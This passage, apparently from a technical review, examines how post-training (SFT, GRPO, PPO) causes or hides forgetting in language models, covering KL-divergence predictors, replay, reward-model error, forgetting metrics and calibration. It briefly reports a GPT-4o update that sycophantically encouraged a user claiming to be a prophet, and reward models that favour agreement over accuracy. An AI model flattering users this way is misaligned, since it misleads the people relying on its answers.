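SFT gained more than GRPO on instructions, so some of its extra loss there may have come from learning more. Learning more can't explain the difference on Countdown, where GRPO gained more than twice as much as SFT and lost nothing on average. The Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after GRPO. The fall to zero may mean that the model had started answering ordinary requests in the wrong way, not that it had lost all the knowledge it needed.

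Both studies started from models that had already been through post-training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) instead trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens. They saved checkpoints during this training and applied reinforcement learning or SFT to each, using mathematics problems. The reward was again verifiable.

On six benchmarks outside mathematics, SFT lowered scores by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them essentially unchanged. Giving SFT about 23 worked solutions per problem instead of one didn't prevent the loss. And the reinforcement learning had done more than leave the model alone: starting from a checkpoint that had seen only 4 billion tokens, it raised accuracy on school mathematics from about 2% to 18%. (Some runs from early checkpoints failed to improve, and this figure leaves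 them out.)

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the declines in general ability people attribute to reinforcement learning come largely from the SFT stage before it. InstructGPT's decline on DROP fits this conclusion, but its declines on SQuADv2 and French translation don't, because they came mostly after SFT, during training against a learned reward.

### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

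Shenfeld and colleagues propose that the amount of forgetting depends on how far the policy moves on the new task, whichever method moves it. Their measure is

$$E_{x \sim \text{new task}}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where π_0 is the starting model and π the trained one. This averages over the starting model's responses, whereas the usual training penalty averages over the trained model's. It becomes very large if training nearly eliminates responses that used to be common. In the Canberra example the two versions are close, at 0.42 for this measure and 0.47 for the penalty.

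To test the idea, the researchers used a small network that had learned to recognise both clothing and handwritten digits. For digits, the network only had to get odd or even right, so any even number was a correct answer for a picture of a 4. They trained it further on digits alone, with about 500 runs for each method, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A quadratic function of KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. Measures of how much the parameters had changed explained only 34% to 58%.

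In the language models, the KL curve explained 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL divergence and accuracy.

They also tested whether changing the divergence would change the forgetting. For the digit task, they calculated which correct labels were closest to the starting model's own answers. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning gave about the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. So the choice of training responses seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm.

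*Retaining by Doing* reports a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between the same KL measure and losses on other tasks across 18 trained models. Those models came from two starting models, three training methods and three tasks. A correlation of 0.52 means that a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation (0.52² ≈ 0.27). A quadratic curve might explain more, so the gap between 27% and 71% may overstate the disagreement.

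Part of the problem is that KL values aren't comparable between tasks. A Llama model trained with GRPO on Countdown reached a KL divergence of 70.6 with no average drop in performance on other tasks. A Qwen model trained on its own correct answers to MMLU questions reached only 3.0 but lost 14.0 points on other tasks. Still, for every combination of starting model and task, GRPO had the smallest divergence and the smallest performance loss. KL divergence therefore separates GRPO from SFT quite well, but is worse at predicting which of two SFT runs will forget more.

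### Why on-policy training might forget less

Both studies trace the difference to on-policy data, but they explain its effect differently.

According to Shenfeld and colleagues, on-policy training tends to find the solution nearest the starting model. Suppose the digit network is given a picture of a 4 and assigns 16% probability to each of the five even digits and 4% to each odd digit. Reinforcement learning can shift the odd digits' probability equally to the even ones, leaving each at 20%. The KL divergence from the starting model, averaged over the trained model's answers, is then log(1/0.8), or 0.22. SFT with "0" as the label for every even picture puts all the probability on 0, and the divergence is log(1/0.16), or 1.83. Both networks get every answer right, but the SFT network has moved much further from the starting model.

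The researchers prove that, under simplifying assumptions, policy-gradient training with a yes-or-no reward converges to the policy closest to the starting one among those that always earn the reward. Neural networks don't generally satisfy one of these assumptions, which concerns the set of policies the model can represent. The theorem may therefore explain a tendency towards nearby solutions, but it doesn't guarantee one in practice.

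*Retaining by Doing* treats the policy as a distribution with separate peaks, or modes, one for existing knowledge and another for the new task. In this account, SFT penalises the model for giving any example response a low probability, so the model spreads probability to cover the examples and may take some from the old mode. Reinforcement learning adjusts responses that the model already gives, so it can move the new mode and leave the old one in place.

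The researchers simulated this with bell curves. When the policy had two modes, learning the new task by imitation reduced the overlap with old knowledge by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, while reinforcement learning preserved almost all of it. When the policy had only one mode, reinforcement learning reduced the overlap more than imitation did, by 0.70 compared with 0.64. Reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was further from anything the policy already did. On this account, its advantage depends on the model already having a suitable mode to adapt.

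The Countdown result fits this second account better. A model could greatly change how it solves number puzzles, and so have a large KL divergence on them, without changing its behaviour on other tasks.

Both groups also ruled out some other explanations. Reinforcement learning makes good responses more likely, as SFT does, but it also makes bad ones less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether this difference mattered by training on chemistry with two on-policy methods and two offline ones. In each pair, only one method learned from wrong answers. The two on-policy methods behaved alike, and both stayed closer to the starting model than the offline methods did. In *Retaining by Doing*, removing the KL penalty made little difference except when Llama models were trained on instructions. REINFORCE, which doesn't compare responses to the same prompt as GRPO does, learned less but mostly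 caused similarly small losses.

One result fits poorly with a simple version of the nearest-solution account. *Retaining by Doing* also tested SFT on the starting model's own correct responses. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with unlimited samples, filtering a model's responses in this way gives exactly the nearest perfect policy. Yet when the smallest Llama model was trained this way on MMLU, it lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 points for GRPO. Its KL divergence reached 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO, so it had moved much further than it needed to.

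The training set had at most five responses per prompt, and the model went through it twice. Repeated training on a small fixed sample may have pushed the model well past the distribution the sample came from. When the researchers generated new responses at the start of each pass, the Qwen models learned about as much as with ordinary SFT, or more, and forgot little or nothing. This suggests that the training responses need to be updated as the model changes.

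### Forgetting during reinforcement learning

On-policy training can also cause forgetting. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) studied models that lost abilities while training on a fixed set of prompts. They call this forgetting endogenous because it comes from changes that training itself makes to the data.

GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and scores each one relative to the group's average. If they are all right or all wrong, every relative score is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. With eight responses and a success rate of p, the chance of getting a useful signal is

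$$1 - p^{8} - (1-p)^{8}$$

When a model samples eight answers to a prompt, the chance that they include both successes and failures is 99% if it succeeds half the time, 34% if it succeeds 95% of the time and 8% at 99%. Methods that score answers relative to each other get no training signal from the reward when every answer receives the same one, so prompts that the model has mastered mostly drop out of training. Later updates from other prompts can then undo what it learned.

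An average score can hide these losses, so Shen and colleagues split the change in two. Let m_t be the success rate on a question at checkpoint t, and M_t the best rate at any checkpoint so far. Averaged over the questions,

$$\underbrace{m_t - m_0}_{\text{net change}} = \underbrace{(M_t - m_0)}_{\text{attained gain}} - \underbrace{(M_t - m_t)}_{\text{unrecovered loss}}$$

If success on a question rises from 20% to 90% and then falls to 60%, the attained gain is 70 points, the unrecovered loss is 30 and the net change is 40. Taking the best of many noisy measurements can exaggerate both the gain and the loss, so comparisons between runs are more reliable than the individual figures.

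To isolate the effect of the changing data, the researchers saved successful responses from reinforcement learning runs and used them for SFT. They trained one model on the responses in their original order and another on the same responses shuffled. The original order produced more unrecovered loss in all six combinations of model and subject. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, the loss was 7.9 points in the original order and 3.6 when shuffled. The original order also produced higher attained gains in all six combinations, but the losses outweighed this advantage in four.

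The loss of mastered prompts from the training data can't fully explain the forgetting, because similar forgetting occurred when the researchers put the all-correct groups back. The model's responses to a given prompt also change during training, so later data can differ from earlier data even when the prompts are the same.

A training run can't shuffle in responses from its own future, but it can reuse past ones. Shen and colleagues stored successful responses and added a small imitation term that kept them likely, favouring prompts on which the model rarely succeeded. This method, called replay, reduced unrecovered loss in seven of eight settings. The table shows three of them:

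| Task and model | Method | Final accuracy | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | Standard | 34.4 | 28.2 | 17.5 |
| | Replay | 41.3 | 22.1 | 4.5 |
| Coding, Llama 3.2 3B | Standard | 60.5 | 45.8 | 9.1 |
| | Replay | 59.6 | 42.4 | 6.6 |
| Letter-arithmetic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | Standard | 31.8 | 31.5 | 0.2 |
| | Replay | 58.6 | 59.9 | 1.7 |

In mathematics, replay reduced the gain but reduced the loss by more. In the coding example, it slightly lowered final accuracy. Replay had more loss left to recover on the puzzles than in the other settings, because standard training had largely stopped improving within 150 steps. By then, the model no longer produced correct answers to some puzzles it had previously solved, so it received no reward from which to relearn them.

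Replay need not conflict with the evidence for on-policy data, because the old responses are the model's own earlier successes and it continues to train on new responses alongside them. The experiments measured forgetting on questions of the kind used in training, not on unrelated benchmarks. An ability that the training prompts never require could be more vulnerable, since the reward would not help the model recover it.

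### When one choice affects several tasks

Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward can also wipe out performance on other tasks, at least in a model built to show this. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) used a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model and a set of easy science questions. Each question appeared with either label A or label B, which created two tasks that required the same knowledge.

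The researchers used SFT to teach the model two response patterns. In one, it began with "I am Alice", answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B. In the other, it began with "I am Bob" and did the reverse. After SFT, the model chose each name about half the time.

They then applied reinforcement learning to questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. On the same questions labelled B, accuracy fell from 40% to zero because the model now nearly always responded as Alice and refused. The model could still answer the questions, since its accuracy under label A was close to the original Gemma model's 65%. Training on B had the opposite effect.

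A simple equation describes the change. If the model chooses pattern i with probability w_i, and that pattern earns an average reward of r_i on the training prompts, then reinforcement learning changes the pattern's underlying score η_i at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

where r̄ is the average reward over all patterns. The scores of patterns that earn more than average rise and the others fall, however those patterns behave on other prompts.

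The effect also occurred with six labels and 20 response patterns. Training on labels A, D and F raised accuracy on those labels to about 60% and lowered accuracy on B, C and E to zero. In another version, the researchers replaced the labels with two kinds of question, science and reading comprehension. Training on one kind again reduced accuracy on the other to zero.

This case also shows a weakness in using KL divergence on the trained task to predict forgetting. If training cut Bob's share of responses from 50% to 1%, and Alice and Bob each behaved as before, the divergence by Shenfeld and colleagues' measure would be only about 1.6. Several GRPO runs in *Retaining by Doing* had larger divergences with almost no loss on other tasks. So a small change on the training prompts can be harmless or disastrous, depending on what else it affects.

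Barzdukas and colleagues stress that the setup is artificial. They trained the model to link its choice of name to refusals on other tasks, and ordinary models may have no connection that strong. The experiment shows that such a failure is possible but doesn't estimate how common it is. A milder version could occur if training encouraged a general habit, such as refusing or giving long answers, on some prompts and the model applied it to others.

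### What a learned reward could change

The experiments in this section that compared training methods or tracked forgetting mostly used verifiable rewards, but the KL formula holds for any reward, including a faulty one. If a reward model's score is the true quality u plus an error e, the optimum multiplies each response's starting probability by

$$e^{(u+e)/\beta} = e^{u/\beta}\,e^{e/\beta}$$

so training amplifies the error exactly as it amplifies the quality. In the Canberra example, suppose the reward model mistakenly gives 1 to "Sydney" and 0 to both correct answers. "Sydney" then rises from 20% to 65%, and the chance of a correct answer falls from 80% to 35%. The average reward, the KL divergence and the strict grader's score all change by the same amounts as before. Only a check of the content would reveal that the first policy had become more accurate and the second much less so.

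Consistent errors in a reward model are probably more harmful than random ones. Overrating one odd answer may have only a small effect, but overrating agreement on many kinds of prompt pushes the language model towards the same habit each time. Lambert warns that preference data can place too much weight on being supportive or confident and too little on accuracy. His example is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, after which the model encouraged a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet.

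The theorem about nearby solutions doesn't extend easily to a reward model's scores. It assumes that every response scores either 0 or 1, so many policies achieve a perfect score and training can converge to the one closest to the starting policy. A reward model gives finely graded scores, and usually one response to a prompt scores highest. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives that response, even if the starting policy rarely did. On-policy training may still move towards that policy gradually, but the theorem no longer gives a reason to expect the final policy to be close to the starting one.

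Graded scores also change which prompts contribute to training. A fixed check gives a group of eight correct answers the same score, so the group produces no update. A reward model would almost always score the eight differently, so the policy would keep moving towards whichever style scored best. This might reduce forgetting by keeping mastered prompts in training, or increase it by continuing to change the policy after the answers have stopped improving. Replay depends on knowing which past responses were successful, so if the reward model chose them, replay could preserve that model's mistakes.

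Earlier results with learned rewards show that on-policy training doesn't guarantee small losses in other abilities. PPO is on-policy, yet some scores fell sharply for InstructGPT and for Kim and Seo's models, but MMLU scores hardly changed for Ivison and colleagues' models. None of these experiments compared PPO with SFT at the same in-distribution gain, so we don't know whether SFT would have done more or less damage.

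The studies of forgetting did not test whether on-policy training keeps its advantage over SFT when the reward is learned, whether KL divergence still predicts forgetting, or how much reward-model error adds to it. Coding would suit an experiment because software tests and a reward model can both score the same programs. Researchers could train copies of one checkpoint on the same prompts, using the tests as the reward for some copies and the reward model for others. They could then match the copies on the share of their programs that pass held-out tests and compare their scores on unrelated benchmarks.

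## Does a changed score mean changed knowledge?

Average benchmark scores can be a misleading measure of what a model knows. The average can stay level while the model loses some answers and gains others. It can also fall when the model still knows the answers but words them differently, declines to give them or needs a different prompt.

### Counting questions lost and gained

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared models question by question. Let a_i be 1 if the model answers question i correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Over N questions,

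$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=1,\; a_i^{\text{post}}=0\}, \qquad BT = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=0,\; a_i^{\text{post}}=1\}$$

F is forgetting, the share of questions that went from right to wrong. BT is backward transfer, the share that went from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is BT − F, so a model that rises from 70% to 71% may have lost nothing, or it may have lost 20 questions in every 100 and gained 21. (Shen and colleagues' attained gain and unrecovered loss also separate gains from losses, but they follow each question through a single training run.)

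The distinction matters most for facts, because remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. After instruction tuning, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B had forgotten the answers to 8.0% of the questions and gained the answers to another 8.9%, so about one question in six had changed while the average moved by about a point.

### Correcting for guesses

Those percentages include a correction for guessing. On a multiple-choice test, a lucky guess before training and an unlucky one afterwards look like forgetting. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among k options. A guesser is wrong k − 1 times for every time it is right, so a model with accuracy ā owes (1 − ā)/(k − 1) of its score to luck. They estimate chance forgetting by multiplying the lucky share before training by the error rate after it:

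$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,\big(1-\bar a^{\text{post}}\big)$$

They subtract this from F and replace any negative result with zero. The chance figure for backward transfer is the same, so the correction normally doesn't change the difference between F and backward transfer.

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%. Lucky guesses account for 20/3, or about 6.7, points of the score before training. The error rate after training is 30%, so chance forgetting is 30% of 6.7, or about 2 points. If raw forgetting is 10 points, corrected forgetting is 8. Harmon and colleagues give about 6 for the same example, which doesn't follow from their formula.

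The formula also seems to subtract too little. It applies the 30% error rate to the lucky guesses, but that rate covers all the questions, including those the model knows, while the lucky guesses were all on questions it didn't know. If the model still doesn't know those answers, it will get three quarters of them wrong next time, which makes chance forgetting 5 points and the corrected figure 5. The published formula would be right if training had taught the model 60% of the answers it had guessed correctly, the same share it knows of the whole test after training.

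The example itself is also unlikely under these assumptions. For raw forgetting to equal the 10-point fall in accuracy, no wrong answer can have become right, yet a model that guesses again should get some of those questions right by luck. Here is what the guessing model predicts if training taught the model nothing new and only made it forget:

| Questions | Share of test | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
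|---|---|---|---|
| Known before and after | 60.0 | 60.0 | 0.0 |
| Known before, then forgotten | 13.3 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| Never known, guessed right before | 6.7 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Never known, guessed wrong before | 20.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |

Raw forgetting is 15 points and raw backward transfer is 5. The published correction reduces these to 13 and 3. The corrected forgetting is close to the true loss of 13.3, but only because two errors almost cancel. The formula subtracts too little for lucky guesses, and it doesn't count forgotten answers that the model then guesses correctly. The corrected backward transfer should be 0, because the model learned nothing.

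Real models may guess less randomly than the worked example assumes. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, appears to have changed very little from its starting model, and the comparison gave 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer after the correction. If the models had guessed afresh on every four-option question they didn't know, about 3% of each would have remained. Models probably tend to repeat their wrong answers, which makes the correction less important than the example suggests. The INTELLECT-2 figures also roughly indicate how much change to expect from noise, although a weaker model might vary more.

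### Results by stage, subject and size

Harmon and colleagues studied almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 benchmarks. The table shows corrected results for some of them, as percentages of questions.

| Training | Model | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, mainly on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct 3B | 8.5 | 10.5 |
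| | Qwen2.5 Instruct 32B | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Reasoning, from a pretrained model | QwQ-32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 8.7 | 14.3 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| | s1.1 32B | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, much data | OpenThinker2 32B | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |

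Instruction tuning and reasoning training usually added more correct answers than they removed. Larger models tended to forget less, even though they knew more to begin with. Harmon and colleagues estimate that before instruction tuning, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model knew 50.2% of the answers and the 32-billion-parameter one knew 72.3%. Measured against those estimates, the smaller model forgot about 17% of what it knew and the larger one about 9%.

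The largest gains were in mathematics and logic. QwQ-32B gained 22.5% of the mathematics questions and lost 1.5%. Its worst losses were in the groups labelled "culture", at 15.7%, and "knowledge", at 13.2%. Those labels are broader than the tests behind them: the culture group has only two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films, and the knowledge group includes counting objects and answering questions about a passage. In liberal arts, which includes history, law and philosophy, QwQ-32B lost 3.1% and gained 6.3%. These results are weak evidence for a broad loss of factual knowledge.

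The prompts also differed between models. When a comparison started from a pretrained model, only the pretrained model received worked examples. On MMLU, it also had to answer without writing out its reasoning, while the post-trained model reasoned first. Some of QwQ-32B's gain in mathematics could come from the difference in prompts. Comparisons that start from an instruction-tuned model avoid this problem, and in those, the 32-billion-parameter s1.1 and OpenThinker2 models gained about 10% in mathematics.

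These results can't isolate the effect of a learned reward, because Harmon and colleagues pooled reinforcement learning with SFT after finding similar patterns in both, and they did not separate models by type of reward. The R1-Distill models, for instance, learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's responses.

Harmon and colleagues also read individual responses and found that some of the largest losses had little to do with knowledge. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct often ignored the instructions and sometimes produced random text in several languages. When the answer options were numbers, code-reasoning models gave the number instead of the letter, and some put their answers inside Python code. Scores for the Qwen2.5-Coder models depended heavily on the prompt. The models seemed to have forgotten a lot when given a chat-style prompt with no examples, but much less when given worked examples.

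### The same model with a different prompt

Changing the prompt can change a model's score substantially even when its parameters stay the same. On TruthfulQA with sample answers in the prompt, 75.5% of the answers from OpenAI's largest plain PPO model were true, and nearly all of those were also informative. When OpenAI added the "I have no comment" instruction to the same prompt, the share of true answers rose to 94.4%, but the share that were both true and informative fell to 58.8%, so more than a third of the answers were true but uninformative. If reinforcement learning made a model this cautious, its score would fall sharply on a benchmark that gives no credit for declining to answer.

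InstructGPT's results on DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, suggest that the same model can have one loss that goes away when the prompt includes examples and another that remains. Without examples, the largest SFT model scored 11.7 points below GPT-3, and plain PPO scored 14.5 below. When the prompt included four other passages with questions and answers, GPT-3 scored 35.3, the SFT model 35.9 and plain PPO 27.8.

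The four examples removed the SFT model's whole deficit, so it could still find the answers. It probably scored lower without them because the questions alone no longer prompted it to answer in only a few words. With the same examples, plain PPO stayed 7.5 points behind GPT-3. About half of its deficit therefore seems to have the same cause as the SFT model's, and the other half must have another cause. The PPO model may have become worse at reading or arithmetic, or it may have acquired a style of answering too strong for four examples to override.

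Without examples in the prompt, the version of InstructGPT that kept training on pretraining text scored only 2.1 points higher on DROP than plain PPO. With examples, it scored 33.3, which is 5.5 points higher than plain PPO. Training on pretraining text mostly restored the part of the lost performance that examples couldn't, as one would expect if the two parts had different causes.

The 6-billion-parameter models followed the same pattern on DROP, but the pattern was less clear on the other tests. On SQuADv2 with examples, the SFT model was still 3.9 points behind GPT-3, and the plain PPO model was 17.8 points behind. In French translation, adding examples increased the SFT model's deficit from 2.0 to 4.9 points. The PPO model also started from a different SFT model, so these comparisons only approximately isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

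### Reinforcement learning and recall

If training can hide knowledge, it might also bring out hidden knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) compares eight pairs of released models, each with an instruction-tuned version and a reasoning version. In one test, MedConceptsQA, models identify the meaning of medical codes. These codes form a hierarchy, so a model can work down from a chapter to a group of codes and then to a specific procedure.

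DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1% and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.8% when prompted for only the answer. When prompted to work through the hierarchy, they scored 71.7% and 79.2%, which cut the gap from 23.7 points to 7.5. Across the eight pairs of models, the reasoning models led by 6 to 27 points with the answer-only prompt, but three of them fell slightly behind with the hierarchy prompt.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the instruction-tuned models had the knowledge but lacked a way to reach it. However, any kind of reasoning before answering may have helped these models, and only the structured prompt had them do it. The direct prompt made them answer at once, while the reasoning models could still think first. A second prompt asked for an explanation after the answer, too late to improve it. The comparisons are also observational, because the released models differ in much more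 than reinforcement learning.

Zhang and colleagues addressed that last problem in a controlled experiment. They took questions from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, and counted how often each question's subject and answer appeared near each other in a large public collection of pretraining text. They trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct on 731 questions whose subject and answer never appeared together, and tested it on 208 whose subject and answer appeared together more than 100 times. The model had failed each question in both sets three times. The two sets asked about different relations, such as directors and authors in training and composers and capitals in the test.

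The verifiable reward was 1 if a response contained an accepted answer and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised accuracy on the test set from 0 to 10.1%, or 21 questions. SFT on the same training questions reached 0.96%, or two questions. Since training didn't include the test facts, the extra 19 answers probably came from knowledge the model already had.

SFT on a fixed set of the model's own correct responses reached only 2.4%, while SFT on new ones collected for every batch reached 9.6%, statistically indistinguishable from GRPO. This agrees with the evidence from *Retaining by Doing* that the training responses need to be updated as the model changes.

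The gain is real but small, since the model still got about 90% of the test questions wrong. The starting score was zero partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. A model that fails a question three times may succeed on the fourth attempt without any training, although SFT's two correct answers suggest that this effect was slight. Rewarding any response that contains the right answer can also encourage a model to name several candidates.

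In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with another verifiable reward, which gave full credit for an exact match and half credit for a response that contained the answer. To guard against lists of guesses, they had a second model extract a single answer from each response. The table compares strict scoring with scoring of the extracted answer.

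| Test | Exact match before | Exact match after | Extracted answer before | Extracted answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5 | 63.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 6.0 | 18.2 | 30.7 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 7.5 | 17.0 | 25.5 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

On TriviaQA, exact match rose by 27.1 points, but the score for extracted answers rose by only 9.9. Nearly two thirds of the apparent gain came from stating answers in the required form, which the reward had explicitly encouraged. The remaining improvement carried over to Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which the model hadn't trained on, but the gain on SimpleQA was too small to be statistically significant. Answer format may have had the reverse effect on InstructGPT, lowering its reading scores because its reward favoured full sentences.

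Neither study used a learned reward. Training with a preference model might also teach a language model to search its memory, if people prefer the accurate answers that result. But the preference model might instead reward confident answers whether or not the search succeeded.

### Tests for lost and unexpressed knowledge

Researchers can test in several ways whether a model still has knowledge it no longer shows. All of these tests are better at proving that the knowledge remains than that it is gone.

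**Few-shot prompts** are the easiest check to run. If examples restore the score, as they did for the SFT model on DROP, the ability was still there. If they don't, the model may have lost the ability, or the examples may not have overcome a habit it learned in training. Examples also help the model from before training, so both models should be tested with the same ones. They are a poor choice for tests of caution or safety, because the examples show the model how to behave.

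Comparing **answer likelihoods** avoids the problem of wording, because the model doesn't write an answer. The test measures which of several given answers the model assigns the highest probability. OpenAI scored HellaSwag this way, and its largest plain PPO model was still 3.2 points behind GPT-3 with examples in the prompt, a loss that the form of a written answer can't explain. But reinforcement learning acts directly on probabilities, and it can make one phrasing less likely without affecting the model's knowledge of the fact. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, the short answer "Canberra" became less likely, but its odds against "Sydney" didn't change. It is therefore safer to compare a right answer with a wrong one in the same style than to track the right answer's probability alone. The test also misses knowledge that a model reaches only by reasoning first, and it requires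 access to the model's probabilities.

**Brief retraining** means giving the model a little practice at the old task, then testing it on facts left out of the practice. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then took copies of the model saved at different points during fine-tuning and retrained each for one pass on half of the original questions. Accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the copy from the end of fine-tuning.

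The biographies were random, so practice on one half couldn't reveal the facts in the other. On real benchmarks, though, practice questions may teach related facts or general test-taking skill. A useful control would be to give the same practice to the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning and then compare the two models. The biography practice was also brief only in a relative sense, since it covered 50,000 people, half of the original set.

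Sometimes recall returns with no practice at all. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, also used invented biographies and supervised fine-tuning. In one experiment, recall of some old facts collapsed as the model began to learn new ones, partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, and then slowly declined. They explained this with a small model in which each fact has a key, k, that consists of a part shared by all facts and a part of its own. If α measures how much the keys share, then learning new facts moves the internal representation h of every old fact by approximately

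$$\frac{dh_{\text{old}}}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta_{\text{new}}$$

where the last term is the average error gradient over the new facts. The same vector applies to every old fact, so they all shift together towards the kind of answer the new facts need. The differences between them survive, but the model now picks the wrong kind of answer. Once it has learned the new facts, a normalisation step in the network makes the shift unhelpful, and training reverses it. Smaller changes to individual facts keep building up, and those cause the lasting loss.

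Palit and colleagues restored old facts in a pretrained language model by removing a single direction from each weight update. A learned reward that favours one manner of answering on every prompt might cause a similar shared shift, though nobody has shown this. Their result also means that a score from one checkpoint isn't enough to determine whether a collapse is temporary or permanent.

**Repeated sampling** looks for correct answers that the model gives only occasionally. If the chance of a correct answer is p, the chance of seeing at least one in n attempts is

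$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A model that answers a question correctly 5% of the time has a 64% chance of giving the right answer at least once in 20 attempts, and a 99.4% chance in 100 attempts. Repeated sampling is useless for multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among four options has a 99.7% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Guessing is also a problem, though a smaller one, for open questions with few plausible answers, such as those asking for the name of a country. Reinforcement learning also tends to make responses less varied, so the trained model may repeat one wrong answer while still storing the right one.

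Even a very large number of samples can miss a fact if the model answers immediately. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning first produced correct answers that were otherwise practically unreachable, even though the questions were simple factual ones that needed no chain of logic. However, when the model invented facts while reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

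In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the original text leading up to each fact. A fact counted as stored if the model, given this text, could complete it or answer a question about the fact in more than half of eight graded responses. It counted as known if the model passed four separate questions without the text, including two that asked about the fact in reverse. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25–33% without thinking. With thinking, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

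The size of that gap depends partly on the definitions. A model needs to pass only one of two tests for a fact to count as stored, but all four for it to count as known. If it passed each test independently 90% of the time, 99% of facts would count as stored and only 66% as known, even though the tests were equally hard. The passes aren't independent, so the true effect should be smaller. Calderon and colleagues also tested only finished models. Running the same tests with the same thresholds on checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning would show whether the training had removed facts or made them harder to recall.

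## What changes besides benchmark accuracy?

Accuracy measures how often a model's answers are right, but not how sure the model is, how much its answers vary between attempts, or how readily it agrees with the user. Post-training can change all of these while accuracy stays the same. A single change can also help one use of a model and harm another.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts N answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

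$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

B_m is the set of answers in bin m, and acc and conf are their accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, then gives 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0. The first bin holds 60 of the 100 answers, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09.

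OpenAI plotted GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU. Before post-training, the probability the model gave to each option generally matched the chance that the option was correct. After post-training, the two matched much less closely, although average exam scores had barely changed. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of SFT.

Reinforcement learning can make a model's calibration worse without changing its accuracy. Suppose a model cannot distinguish between the two-option questions in a group, and option A is right 70% of the time. Pretraining penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the right answer. If it gives A probability q, its average loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7. If reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers with 1 and wrong ones with 0, the average reward is 0.7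 for A and 0.3 for B. With β at 0.1, the KL-penalised optimum raises A's probability from 70% to 99%. The model's preferred answer is still A, which is right 70% of the time as before.

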